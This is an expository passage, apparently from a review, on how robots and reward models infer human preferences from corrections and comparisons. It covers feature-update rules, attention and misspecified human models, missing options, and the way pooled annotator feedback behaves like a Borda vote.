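The one-at-a-time rule, which followed in 2018, assumes that the person intends each push to correct a single feature, though that feature may change from one push to the next. The robot therefore has to guess which feature the person meant.

Suppose the person disagrees with the robot only about weight $i$. An ideal push would then change the features in the same way as replanning with a slightly different $w_i$ would. Losey and colleagues write this pattern of changes as $J_i = \partial\Phi(\xi_r)/\partial \hat w_i$, and they score each feature by how well the actual push matches its pattern:

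$$P(\Delta\Phi \mid i) \propto \exp\left(\lvert J_i\cdot\Delta\Phi\rvert\right)$$

Computing every $J_i$ during a push is also too slow, so the method simplifies again by treating each weight as if it affected only its own feature. The feature the person most likely meant to correct is then the one that changed most, and the robot updates only that feature's weight. In the coffee example, the new weights are (0.6, 0, 0).

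This simplification ignores that features change together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot that cared more about the laptop would change its path by (0.6, 0.2, 0.1). One that cared more about the edge would change it by (0.6, 0.6, 0.1), because moving away from the edge also takes it away from the laptop. The full formula scores the laptop at 0.46 and the edge at 0.62, so it selects the edge, while the simplified rule selects the laptop.

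The choice of units matters too. If the designer had measured distance from the edge in units half as large, the same push would have changed it by 0.8, and the method would have selected that feature instead. Losey and colleagues normalise their features to be equally sensitive, which is reasonable but still the designer's decision.

Here is how the two rules do after one push, for the same five people as before:

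| What the person cares about | Cosine, all-at-once | Cosine, one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the laptop | 0.80 | 1 |
| Only the edge | 0.53 | 0 |
| Only a longer route | 0.27 | 0 |
| Laptop and edge equally | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| The laptop, but dislikes long routes | 0.60 | 0.89 |

For people with a single motive, the one-at-a-time rule is either exactly right or useless. Suppose everyone has a single motive, and those who don't care about the laptop are equally likely to care about the edge or the longer route. The one-at-a-time rule then has the better average only if the laptop is the motive more than about two-thirds of the time. The rule relies on people mostly succeeding in changing what they meant to change.

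### Why more features make it worse

We can extend the example beyond three features by picturing the weights as an arrow. A push shows only that $w\cdot\Delta\Phi$ is positive, so the arrow lies on one side of a plane at right angles to $\Delta\Phi$. This rules out half of all possible directions, whether the robot tracks two features or two hundred.

Half of the directions is a much vaguer answer when there are more features, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given one. If all directions were equally likely before the push, the average cosine between the true weights and $\Delta\Phi$ would be

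$$\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma((n+1)/2)}$$

for $n$ features, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is about 0.64 for two features, 0.50 for three, 0.26 for ten and 0.08 for a hundred.

These are also the average scores of the all-at-once rule after one push from zero, since its estimate points along $\Delta\Phi$. Under the same assumptions, no other rule could do better, because the remaining directions are spread symmetrically around $\Delta\Phi$. In the coffee example, one-at-a-time would average 0.40, against 0.50 for all-at-once. If one-at-a-time does better in practice, it must be because people's preferences aren't spread evenly over all directions, and in particular because people care about only a few things at a time.

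More pushes help if they change the features in different proportions. With ten features, four pushes at right angles to one another raise the best achievable average from 0.26 to 0.52, and ten raise it to 0.82. With three features, three such pushes reach 0.87. So the number of corrections a robot needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and real pushes are rarely this varied.

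Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) built a learning method on these planes in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*. Each correction rules out the weights on the wrong side of a plane, and they proved that the estimate converges on the true weights as corrections accumulate. The method uses only the direction of a correction. Methods that also use its size can go wrong near the end, when the robot's behavior is almost right and people easily overcorrect. To allow for mistakes, the method averages several corrections before each update, so they need to point the right way only on average.

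Their result that the robot eventually learns the right preferences depends on each new correction narrowing the possibilities in a new direction. Corrections can't keep doing this if two features always move together. Ngui and colleagues simulated a laptop with a cup beside it, in which only the laptop mattered. None of the models they tried could learn this from corrections to the robot's motion, though one came close when they moved the laptop instead.

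### A noisy hand and twelve people

Losey and colleagues tested the two rules first in simulation. A robot carried coffee across a flat world and tracked three features: path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the cup lower and didn't care how close it came to them. When this person pushed perfectly, the two rules performed identically.

The researchers then made the simulated person clumsy, adding random errors and a tendency to pull the cup towards their own body. Over 100 runs, the all-at-once robot at first learned that closeness to the person mattered, and the person had to use later pushes to undo this. The person corrected this robot in 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. However, the simulated person wanted only one thing, as the one-at-a-time rule assumes.

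The rule did less well in the test with real people. Twelve members of the University of California, Berkeley community, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot tracked path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. In one task, its only error was carrying the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Every participant did both tasks with both rules, in varying order.

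The researchers showed participants the path they should teach, which provided a correct answer to compare with the learned weights. They also explained how each rule worked but didn't suggest how to push.

When both features were wrong, one-at-a-time ended with weights significantly closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, there was no significant difference overall. One-at-a-time was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but significantly worse at fixing the height (p < 0.001). Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the rule would have discarded the information they gave about height.

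Across both tasks, the one-at-a-time method made fewer updates in the wrong direction for both the cup's angle (F(1,81) = 44.91) and its height (F(1,81) = 22.02). Participants also reported less need to undo things (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < 0.01). But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and they didn't feel more successful at teaching the task.

Unintended learning does happen, then, and people find it annoying. The study is less informative about crowding, because the robot never had more than three features. In the paper's ten-person study, where the robot had one weight to learn, people needed less force and less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it gave way and then returned to its plan. Losey and colleagues list larger and less intuitive sets of features as future work.

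### When people mean two things at once

An obvious objection to one-at-a-time is that people often push for several reasons. The person in the fourth row of the table cares equally about the laptop and the edge, so all-at-once is clearly better for them.

There is some evidence that people respond to several features when they decide to step in. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal, predicted interventions better than a model that used only path efficiency. No single feature accounted for most of the improvement. That doesn't establish that any one correction had several motives, because different people, or the same person at different times, may have reacted to different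 features.

The Berkeley study partly answers the objection. The one-at-a-time method did best when two things were wrong, presumably because people could fix one and then the other, which works if the two can be fixed separately.

Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) studied a case where a person can't correct one thing without disturbing another in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong end of a table. A person wants to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push has to distort the bag, and the second restores its shape.

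A learner that reads each push separately gets this wrong. In an invented example, the first push improves the bag's destination by 0.5 and worsens its shape by 0.3, while the second improves the destination by 0.2 and the shape by 0.3. After the first push, the all-at-once rule gives the bag's shape a weight of −0.3, as if the person wanted their groceries crushed. After the second, the weight is zero, as if they didn't care about the shape, even though the second push makes little sense unless they did.

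Li and colleagues instead score a whole sequence of $K$ pushes together:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{K}\alpha^{K-t}R(\xi_h^t) - \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{K}\lVert u^t\rVert^2$$

The first sum adds up the reward of the path after each push, and here $\alpha$ sets how much the earlier paths count. The second adds up the effort of the pushes, and $\gamma$ sets how much that effort counts. For each candidate set of weights, the robot compares this score with the highest score a person with those weights could have achieved in $K$ pushes. Someone who didn't care about the bag's shape could have used both pushes to get it to the right place, so the actual sequence is poor evidence for weights that ignore shape.

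They tried this with nine people, who each gave five sequences of corrections to a pair of real arms. The robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates:

| What the learner used | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 82% |
| Each correction separately | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |

Reading the corrections separately was no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. The final path was more informative but left out the order of events. In an online version with 15 people, the final path was about as good as the sequence when there was one robot, but much worse when there were two.

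This answers the objection well, because it recovers a preference for two things that no single push could express. But finding the best possible sequence for each candidate is slow, because the robot has to search over both when to push and how. Li and colleagues do this search in advance for a limited set of candidates. This is easy with three candidates, but the number needed to cover every combination of weights grows exponentially with the number of features.

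### What robots do with corrections now

Few researchers would now use either of the original rules alone. Some have kept the basic update but made it more tolerant of imperfect corrections. *StROL* (Mehta, 2023) adds a learned term to whatever rule the designer supplies, and trains it on simulated people so that noisy and imperfect pushes still lead the robot towards likely weights. The designer has to specify in advance which weights are likely and what sort of mistakes people make.

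Others get more evidence from each correction. Because a correction lasts for a while, Wang compared the corrected and planned motions at 30 matching points instead of once overall. When the learner used a neural network to value the robot's behaviour, the divergence between its inferred goal and the true one fell from 0.70 to 0.07. With an ordinary weighted sum of features, it fell only from 1.70 to 1.57, so the extra comparisons did little to help the kind of learner this section has described. Nobody has yet used these learned values to control a robot.

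When a person steps in is also evidence of their goal. Wang and colleagues found that adding this timing to the position and initial direction of a push helped identify the goal during the correction, except when they included corrections from the very end of the robot's motion. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people tended to release the arm close to the goal anyway.

A robot can also use corrections without inferring a motive. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, 2026) starts with a robot that can already do most of a delicate task. From the corrections, the robot learns when to adjust and which combinations of joint movements to try. It then finds the best adjustment by trial and error, using a separate measure of success. Average success on three tasks rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. This approach suits tasks where success is easy to measure, but it isn't easy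 to measure how much somebody minds coffee near their laptop.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest descendant of the all-at-once rule, and it lets the person talk while they push. A language model identifies which features a remark refers to, and the robot holds the other weights almost fixed. In the coffee example, "watch the edge" would leave only the 0.4 for the edge and raise the cosine from 0.53 to 1. A second language model proposes how far each weight should move, and the robot relies more on the proposal when that model is more confident.

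With 15 non-expert drivers in a simulator, combining pushes with words gave significantly smaller errors than pushes alone (p = 0.040) or words alone (p = 0.015). The drivers' actual remarks were often less helpful than "watch the edge". They said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature, and one driver said "stay away" while moving towards the obstacle.

Abi Nader and colleagues also ran simulations that separate the two uses of language, and these are awkward for the second explanation. If the main problem were not knowing which feature a push was about, then identifying the feature should fix most of it. The simulated driver always pushed as someone with the true weights would, and always spoke about traffic cones:

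| Driving scene | Error, pushes only | Error, pushes plus relevant features | Error, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Identifying the relevant features helped a lot in the two simple scenes and hardly at all in the two crowded ones. It also made almost no difference in a simulated robot-arm task, where the error fell from 0.102 to 0.100. Most of the improvement in that task came from the weights the language model proposed.

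One reason is that the driver intervened only near cones, although they cared even more about other cars in the crowded scenes. A learner could interpret every correction accurately and still learn nothing about the driver's preferences regarding other cars. This missing evidence is a different problem from confusing one feature with another, and it also gets worse as the number of features grows.

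The error from pushes alone fell as the scenes became more crowded. Much of this drop is an artefact, because the measure averages over features and the scenes have four, five, six and six of them. But the last two scenes have the same features and true weights, and the error still fell from 0.45 to 0.32 when the road gained a lane and more obstacles. Extra objects don't necessarily make a push harder to interpret if they add no new features.

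## Explanation three: the learner has a wrong model of the person

In the driving simulation, a learner that assumed the driver watched everything equally could wrongly infer that the driver was content when they made no corrections near other cars. Under the third explanation, most inferences in crowded settings go wrong this way. The learner interprets people's behaviour with a wrong model of how they behave, but with a better model it could recover their preferences from the same data.

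The learner's model of a person can be wrong about what the person attends to, might care about, or was able to do. These mistakes become more likely as objectives and constraints multiply.

### Caring about a feature and attending to it

The noisily rational model has one $\beta$ for the whole choice, so it treats people as equally careful about everything. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a separate strength of attention for each feature. If a person cares about feature $i$ with weight $w_i$ and attends to it with strength $b_i$, the probability that they choose path $\xi$ is

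$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i b_i w_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

For any two paths A and B, it follows that

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_i b_i w_i\,[\phi_i(A) - \phi_i(B)]$$

Suppose path A passes 0.6 further from the laptop than path B and is otherwise the same. The right-hand side is then $0.6\,bw$. By watching enough choices, the learner can find out exactly how often the person picks A, and so work out the product $bw$. But $b$ and $w$ never appear separately, so it can't work out either one:

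| Person | Laptop weight $w$ | Attention $b$ | Product | Chooses the path further from the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent but alert | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares but isn't looking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares a little, alert | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 65% |
| Cares, distracted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 65% |
| Cares, alert | 1 | 5 | 5 | 95% |

The first two people make the same choices, however many the learner observes, but they would want different things from a robot. The second person would be upset to find coffee on the laptop, and the first wouldn't mind.

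Being equally distracted from everything does little harm, because rescaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the robot's plans. Uneven attention can change them. Suppose a person cares equally about keeping the cup upright and keeping it away from the laptop, with a weight of 1 for each, but attends to the cup's angle four times as strongly. The learner infers that uprightness matters four times as much. The person would accept a path that gains 0.6 in distance from the laptop and loses 0.3 in uprightness, for a net gain of 0.3. The robot, using weights of 1 for distance and 4 for uprightness, would calculate a net loss of 0.6 and reject the path.

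This example also shows the third explanation at its strongest. A learner that knew the two strengths of attention could divide them out and recover both weights exactly, except where the attention was zero.

### Do people ignore more when there is more to consider?

Crowding could lead people to spread their attention evenly over more features, which would make their choices noisier, or to ignore some features altogether. More data will make up for the noise but not for the ignored features.

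Economists have looked for both effects with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in attributes such as price and travel time. Economists usually analyze these choices with the noisily rational formula, though they call it by another name.

Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, used an eye tracker to record which attributes people looked at. They had usable recordings from 32 people, mostly staff at Monash University, who chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither. Each person answered eight questions with between three and eight attributes. Half of them started with the simplest questions and half with the most complex. This is the share of people who looked at every attribute for at least one of the medicines:

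| Number of attributes | Joint pain questions | Insomnia questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | not asked |
| 6 | not asked | 56% |
| 8 | 53% | 50% |

Some decline is inevitable because a longer list gives people more chances to miss something. But if people missed each attribute independently, these figures would imply that the chance of missing any one rose from about 2% with three attributes to about 8% with eight. If it had stayed at 2%, 85% of people would still have looked at all eight.

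The number of attributes was a better predictor of missed attributes than time pressure, question order or anything Spinks and Mortimer knew about the participants. Most participants said that all the attributes were potentially relevant to them, which suggests that they missed some through inattention more than indifference. How much they missed also varied from question to question, so a learner couldn't measure someone's attention once and rely on that measurement afterwards.

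However, the sample was small and well educated. The sharpest drop came between four attributes and five, when realistic product labels first appeared, and these may have been harder to read than a plain list.

Asking people what they ignored is less reliable than tracking their eye movements. In *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, Hess (2014) surveyed 916 rail travellers, who chose between tickets with five attributes. Only 24% said they had used all five, and 16% said they had ignored seat reservations, wifi and ticket flexibility. Yet those who claimed to ignore seat reservations still chose as if one were worth £1.11, compared with £5.67 for everyone else. That £1.11 is again the product of how much people cared and how often they looked, so it could come from people who cared little or from people who cared more but looked only occasionally.

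Hess then gave each person six more choices without the attributes they said they had ignored. If the extra attributes had been distorting people's other valuations, removing them should have changed the results. The results did not change systematically, though in one comparison the value people put on wifi fell by more than half.

The evidence on noise is mixed. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied the number of attributes and four other aspects of a travel survey, and found that all five affected how consistently people chose. A handbook chapter, *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment*, cites the same study as evidence that more attributes don't make people less consistent. But the chapter notes that the study went from three attributes to six by splitting existing ones, such as dividing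 total travel time into free-flowing and congested time. This gave people more numbers to read without adding anything new for them to care about. *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, a UK study, found that some of the more complex designs produced less noisy choices.

Caussade and colleagues also found no systematic effect on willingness to pay, which is some evidence against the third explanation. Willingness to pay is one attribute's weight divided by the weight on price. That ratio would stay the same if complexity made people neglect all attributes equally, including price, but it should have changed if complexity regularly made them neglect some attributes more than others.

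So crowding probably makes people overlook more, but there is much less evidence that it distorts the average person's trade-offs. An average can also hide opposite errors in different people, which matters for a robot that usually serves one person at a time. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* calls for better models to distinguish people who ignore an attribute because it doesn't matter to them from those who ignore it to make a hard choice easier.

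### A user who fixes only some things

Simulations let researchers control a user's attention directly. In work from January 2026, Misra and colleagues trained a language model on edits by simulated users, each of whom had a hidden list of preferences about summaries or emails. They compared two kinds of user who would have been happy with the same ideal text. A "strong" user edited every draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user edited each draft to satisfy only a random selection of the preferences, as a busy person might.

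After training, every model wrote 200 texts for a strong user. The cost is the amount of editing that this user then did, relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better:

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
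| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Copying a strong user's summaries nearly halved the amount of editing needed, while copying a weak user's barely reduced it, though the weak user's result varied a good deal between runs. Misra and colleagues had predicted this from theory. If a user has at least probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the ideal text, one round of editing is only guaranteed to close at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the gap between the model's writing and the ideal. A model that copies the edits may be left with the rest of the gap however many edits it trains on, a limit that learning from comparisons doesn't have.

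The summaries support the third explanation well. A different interpretation of the same 20,000 examples of the weak user's edits reduced the cost from 0.93 to 0.36. The emails support it less clearly, since the combined method did worse than comparisons alone. Comparisons also had a problem unrelated to attention, because models trained on them tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. On the strong user's summaries, these models did worse than the untrained model.

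The weak user was also easier to learn from than many people would be. Because it chose its preferences at random, each influenced some of the edits. A person who never gets round to fixing the tone of their emails has zero attention for tone, so their edits can't reveal what tone they like.

### Motives missing from the robot's list

A learner can also be wrong about what people might care about. Suppose the robot tracks only the cup's height above the table, and a person pushes the cup away from their body so that it won't spill on their clothes. If the push also happens to lower the cup, a robot using the all-at-once rule will infer that the person wanted it lower. Keeping a probability for every possible weight on height doesn't help, because all the candidates consider only height.

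*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot estimate $\beta$ along with the weights instead of fixing it. If some set of weights explains the behaviour well, the person looks careful and the estimate is high. If none does, the person looks almost random and the estimate is low. At $\beta = 0$, every path is equally probable under every set of weights, so the robot keeps its earlier beliefs about the weights.

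That calculation is too slow to run during a push, so for corrections they use a shortcut. The robot records the push $u$ and the change it made to the known features. It then finds the gentlest push, $u^*$, that would have made the same change, and calculates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push and $\lambda$ sets how much they mind the effort. A person who meant to change the known features shouldn't have wasted much effort on anything else.

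Suppose someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with 3 units of force and sideways with 1. The squared effort is 10, and a straight push down would have needed 9, so the waste is 1. Someone protecting their clothes pushes sideways with 4 units and, by accident, down with 3. Their squared effort is 25, and a straight push down would still have needed 9, so the waste is 16. The robot's $\hat\beta$ for the second push is one-sixteenth of its value for the first.

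The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the known features explain the push, and shrinks the usual update accordingly:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \hat w + \alpha\,q\,\Delta\Phi$$

This is the all-at-once rule when $q = 1$, and the robot ignores the push when $q = 0$. Because people often change several features by accident, Bobu and colleagues estimate $\hat\beta$ separately for each feature.

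They tested the idea in three studies with 12 people each, all using a robot arm with seven joints. In the first, people showed the robot how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. When the researchers asked them to avoid a laptop, which the robot tracked, the robot had high confidence in the right weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot didn't track, it had low confidence in every set of weights.

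In the second study, people made single corrections, and $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). The third study compared a fixed $\beta$ with an estimated one as people corrected the robot's height or the angle of its cup. When the model lacked the relevant feature, estimating $\beta$ brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target (p = 0.001). When the model included it, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991). With $\beta$ estimated, participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot understood the task any better. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction its model can't explain still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

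The method can also miss the problem. When people in the first study started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. A crowded room is more likely to contain a known feature that happens to fit a person's behavior.

Adding features to the robot's list can supply a missing motive, but it also makes any remaining gaps harder to detect. If a person gives a seven-jointed arm a small push in a direction unrelated to anything the robot tracks, six-sevenths of the squared effort looks wasted on average when the robot has one known feature. That share falls to four-sevenths with three independent features and to zero with seven, because only that exact push would have changed all seven features in the same way. Scoring each feature separately prevents the fall to zero,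 but every extra feature is another chance for an unrelated push to look deliberate. Bobu and colleagues, whose experiments used only a few features, consider this their biggest limitation. They expect that only larger and more varied data will expose a missing motive when the robot has many possible explanations.

They also point out that a low $\hat\beta$ doesn't show whether the robot lacks a feature or has the right features but a wrong model of how people act on them.

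### Options the person didn't have

One such error concerns $C$, the set of options the person could have chosen. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that they spill at least 75% of the coffee every time. A robot that assumes they could have spilled none will infer that they like spilling coffee.

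Suppose the robot considers two people equally likely at first. One has a reward equal to the share of coffee that stays in the cup, and the other has a reward equal to the share that spills. The robot sees one demonstration that spills 75%, and $\beta = 5$. Its conclusion depends heavily on which options it thinks the person had:

| Shares spilled in the options the robot assumes | Probability that the person wants the cup upright |
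|---|---|
| 75% only | 50% |
| 75%, 100% | 78% |
| 50%, 75%, 100% | 50% |
| 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 22% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 8% |

The second row is correct for this person. Including one option they didn't have cancels the evidence, and including two reverses it. More demonstrations make the error worse. With all five options included, three demonstrations like the first would leave the robot 99.9% sure that the person wants to spill the coffee.

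The first row shows the opposite mistake, in which the robot thinks the person had no alternative and so learns nothing from their behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey prove more generally that, if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing. They therefore recommend erring on the side of too few.

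The robot can't just wait for the person to show what else they could do, because someone trying to teach avoids bad demonstrations. If a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and $\beta = 5$, there is at most a 29% chance they will turn it over even once in 50 attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from each demonstration. They add small random errors, and they look for similar motions that need fewer joystick commands and for motions in which the person holds the joystick steadier. They assume the person could have managed all of these. If the alternatives spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

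Ten students tried this with a seven-jointed arm and a joystick that moved in only two directions. They had to reach a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker while the arm shook, and carry coffee while the arm's movement tilted the cup. The new method estimated their preferences more accurately than either a method that assumed they could do anything or one that accounted only for random errors. The students also preferred the new method (p < 0.01).

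The researchers designed all three tasks so that people couldn't do what they wanted. If a skilled person tilted the cup on purpose, a robot making the same assumption could mistake that choice for the best the person could manage.

Adding objectives makes this kind of error more likely because the person has more to coordinate with the same two hands. A constraint the learner doesn't know about has the same effect. For example, the learner that ignored the building manager's 75% cap was also wrong about the person's options.

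### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner can't reliably infer both a person's preferences and their irrationality from behaviour alone. Their result is an objection to the natural response to all these errors, which is to learn the model of the person from data too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews this objection.

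In the coffee example, someone pushes the cup away from the laptop. They may want to protect the laptop and be good at choosing how to do it. They may want to ruin it but consistently choose actions that work against that goal. Or they may want nothing and push cups out of habit. All three accounts predict the same push, and they will make the same predictions about every later one.

This is the attention problem again, with negative attention allowed. Changing the sign of both $b$ and $w$ for any feature leaves their product unchanged. If the person attends to and cares about all eight features, there are $2^8$, or 256, ways to assign the signs that fit the behaviour equally well.

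Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for the simplest overall account of a person's behavior still allows degenerate solutions, such as one in which the person is perfectly self-defeating. Few people would consider such a person simple, but a program that always picks the worst option is about as short as one that always picks the best.

One response is to take the model of the person from psychology. For example, most learners assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that people discount the near future more steeply. Owain Evans and others have built this steeper discounting into reward inference. Skalse and Abate also describe 2021 work by Chan and colleagues, who tried many psychological models and found that a wrong one could cause large errors in the inferred reward. These errors shrank as the model improved. Rohin Shah and others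 tried to learn the model of the person in a separate step from the reward, but met serious practical difficulties.

These replies are consistent with the theorem and rely on information beyond the behaviour. Bobu and colleagues used such information on a small scale when they calibrated $\hat\beta$ on people whom they had told what to correct. Because the researchers already knew the motive, they could learn from the pushes how people act on a motive. Assuming that people never work against themselves also rules out negative attention, and hardly anyone would object to that assumption. But it doesn't rule out zero attention, which is the more likely problem in a crowded setting.

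No model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate study three standard models: a person who always acts optimally, a noisily rational person, and an entropy-regularised one like Cao and colleagues' expert. For each, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the inferred reward to stay correct when real behaviour departs from the model. The conditions depend only on the model, so they apply to any algorithm that uses it.

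The examples above include errors of both kinds. Misjudging how careful a person is overall does little harm. But a learner that is wrong about which features the person attends to, or assumes they had two options they didn't have, can infer the opposite of what they want. Skalse and Abate leave environments with constraints to future work, so their conditions don't yet cover a person who is both imperfect and constrained.

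## Explanation four: several people may have no single preference to recover

Even with a perfect model of each person, a robot couldn't determine what to do when the laptop's owner pushes the cup one way and a colleague pushes it back. Both pushes are deliberate and informative, but the robot runs into a problem when it fits one set of weights to both people. Under the fourth explanation, designers treat pooled feedback as repeated measurements of a single preference, when it is actually a vote. Adding people therefore only establishes what the majority prefers, rather than bringing the average closer to a true shared preference.

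The problem is most familiar from chatbots, because companies usually train one reward model on comparisons from many annotators. Two annotators typically agree on the better answer only about 65% of the time, according to *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term hidden context for influences missing from the data, such as who pushed the cup. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to omit them. Most users save a little reading, but a few miss information they need to afford college. An annotator's objective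 can also be hidden context, and it can vary even within one person.

### A reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out exactly what the usual training method does with hidden context. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another answer in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

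$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

An answer compared with itself counts as half a win.

The proof is short. Suppose the learner has unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and can give every answer its own score $r(a)$. It fits the Bradley–Terry formula by choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every answer $a$

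$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{1+\exp(-[r(a)-r(b)])} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted scores predict for $a$ if it meets every answer once. The right side is its actual number of wins, which is its Borda count times the number of answers. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a review of work applying voting theory to AI, traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 method for scoring tournaments.

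If everyone has the same reward and chooses as the formula assumes, the Borda ranking is also the ranking by reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that in a mixed population it also matches the ranking by average reward when people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because people differ much more about Pell Grants than about most of the assistant's other advice.

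### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty of them gain 1 from getting A instead of B, forty lose 5, and everyone picks the answer they like better. A wins by 60 to 40, so the learner scores it higher, by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$ or about 0.41. But the average gain from A is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

so average utility favours B by 1.4.

Now suppose that the 100 people are identical. Each likes A slightly better, by 0.41, but chooses noisily enough to pick it only 60% of the time. The data are the same as before, but now A is better for everyone. A learner given only anonymous choices can't distinguish these populations, however many people are sampled.

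The problem persists when people sometimes choose the option that is worse for them, which nobody in the first population does. With $\beta = 1$, suppose 82 people gain 1 from A and 18 lose 5.82. The 82 choose A 73% of the time and the 18 almost never do, so A again wins 60% of comparisons, even though average utility is 0.23 higher with B. Someone who would lose 5.82 chooses A only slightly less often than someone who would lose 4, because both almost never choose it.

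*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this obstacle is general. Without information about the annotators, no method can learn how answers rank by average reward if there are at least two answers and two types of user, and the probability of choosing an answer varies continuously with its reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who never make mistakes. The obstacle is what Manski calls an identification problem, like the one the building manager's cap creates, but it would remain even if nobody faced a constraint.

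Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average as the target. They say a sensible way of combining people's rewards should rank the answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums do this, and weighting people unequally needs a special justification. The argument is about which targets are well defined, and someone who cares mainly about the worst-off user could reasonably reject it.

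With more than two answers, the learner's choice can be nobody's favourite. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user rate summaries by length:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With $\beta = 1$, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. It therefore has the highest Borda count, despite having the lowest average reward.

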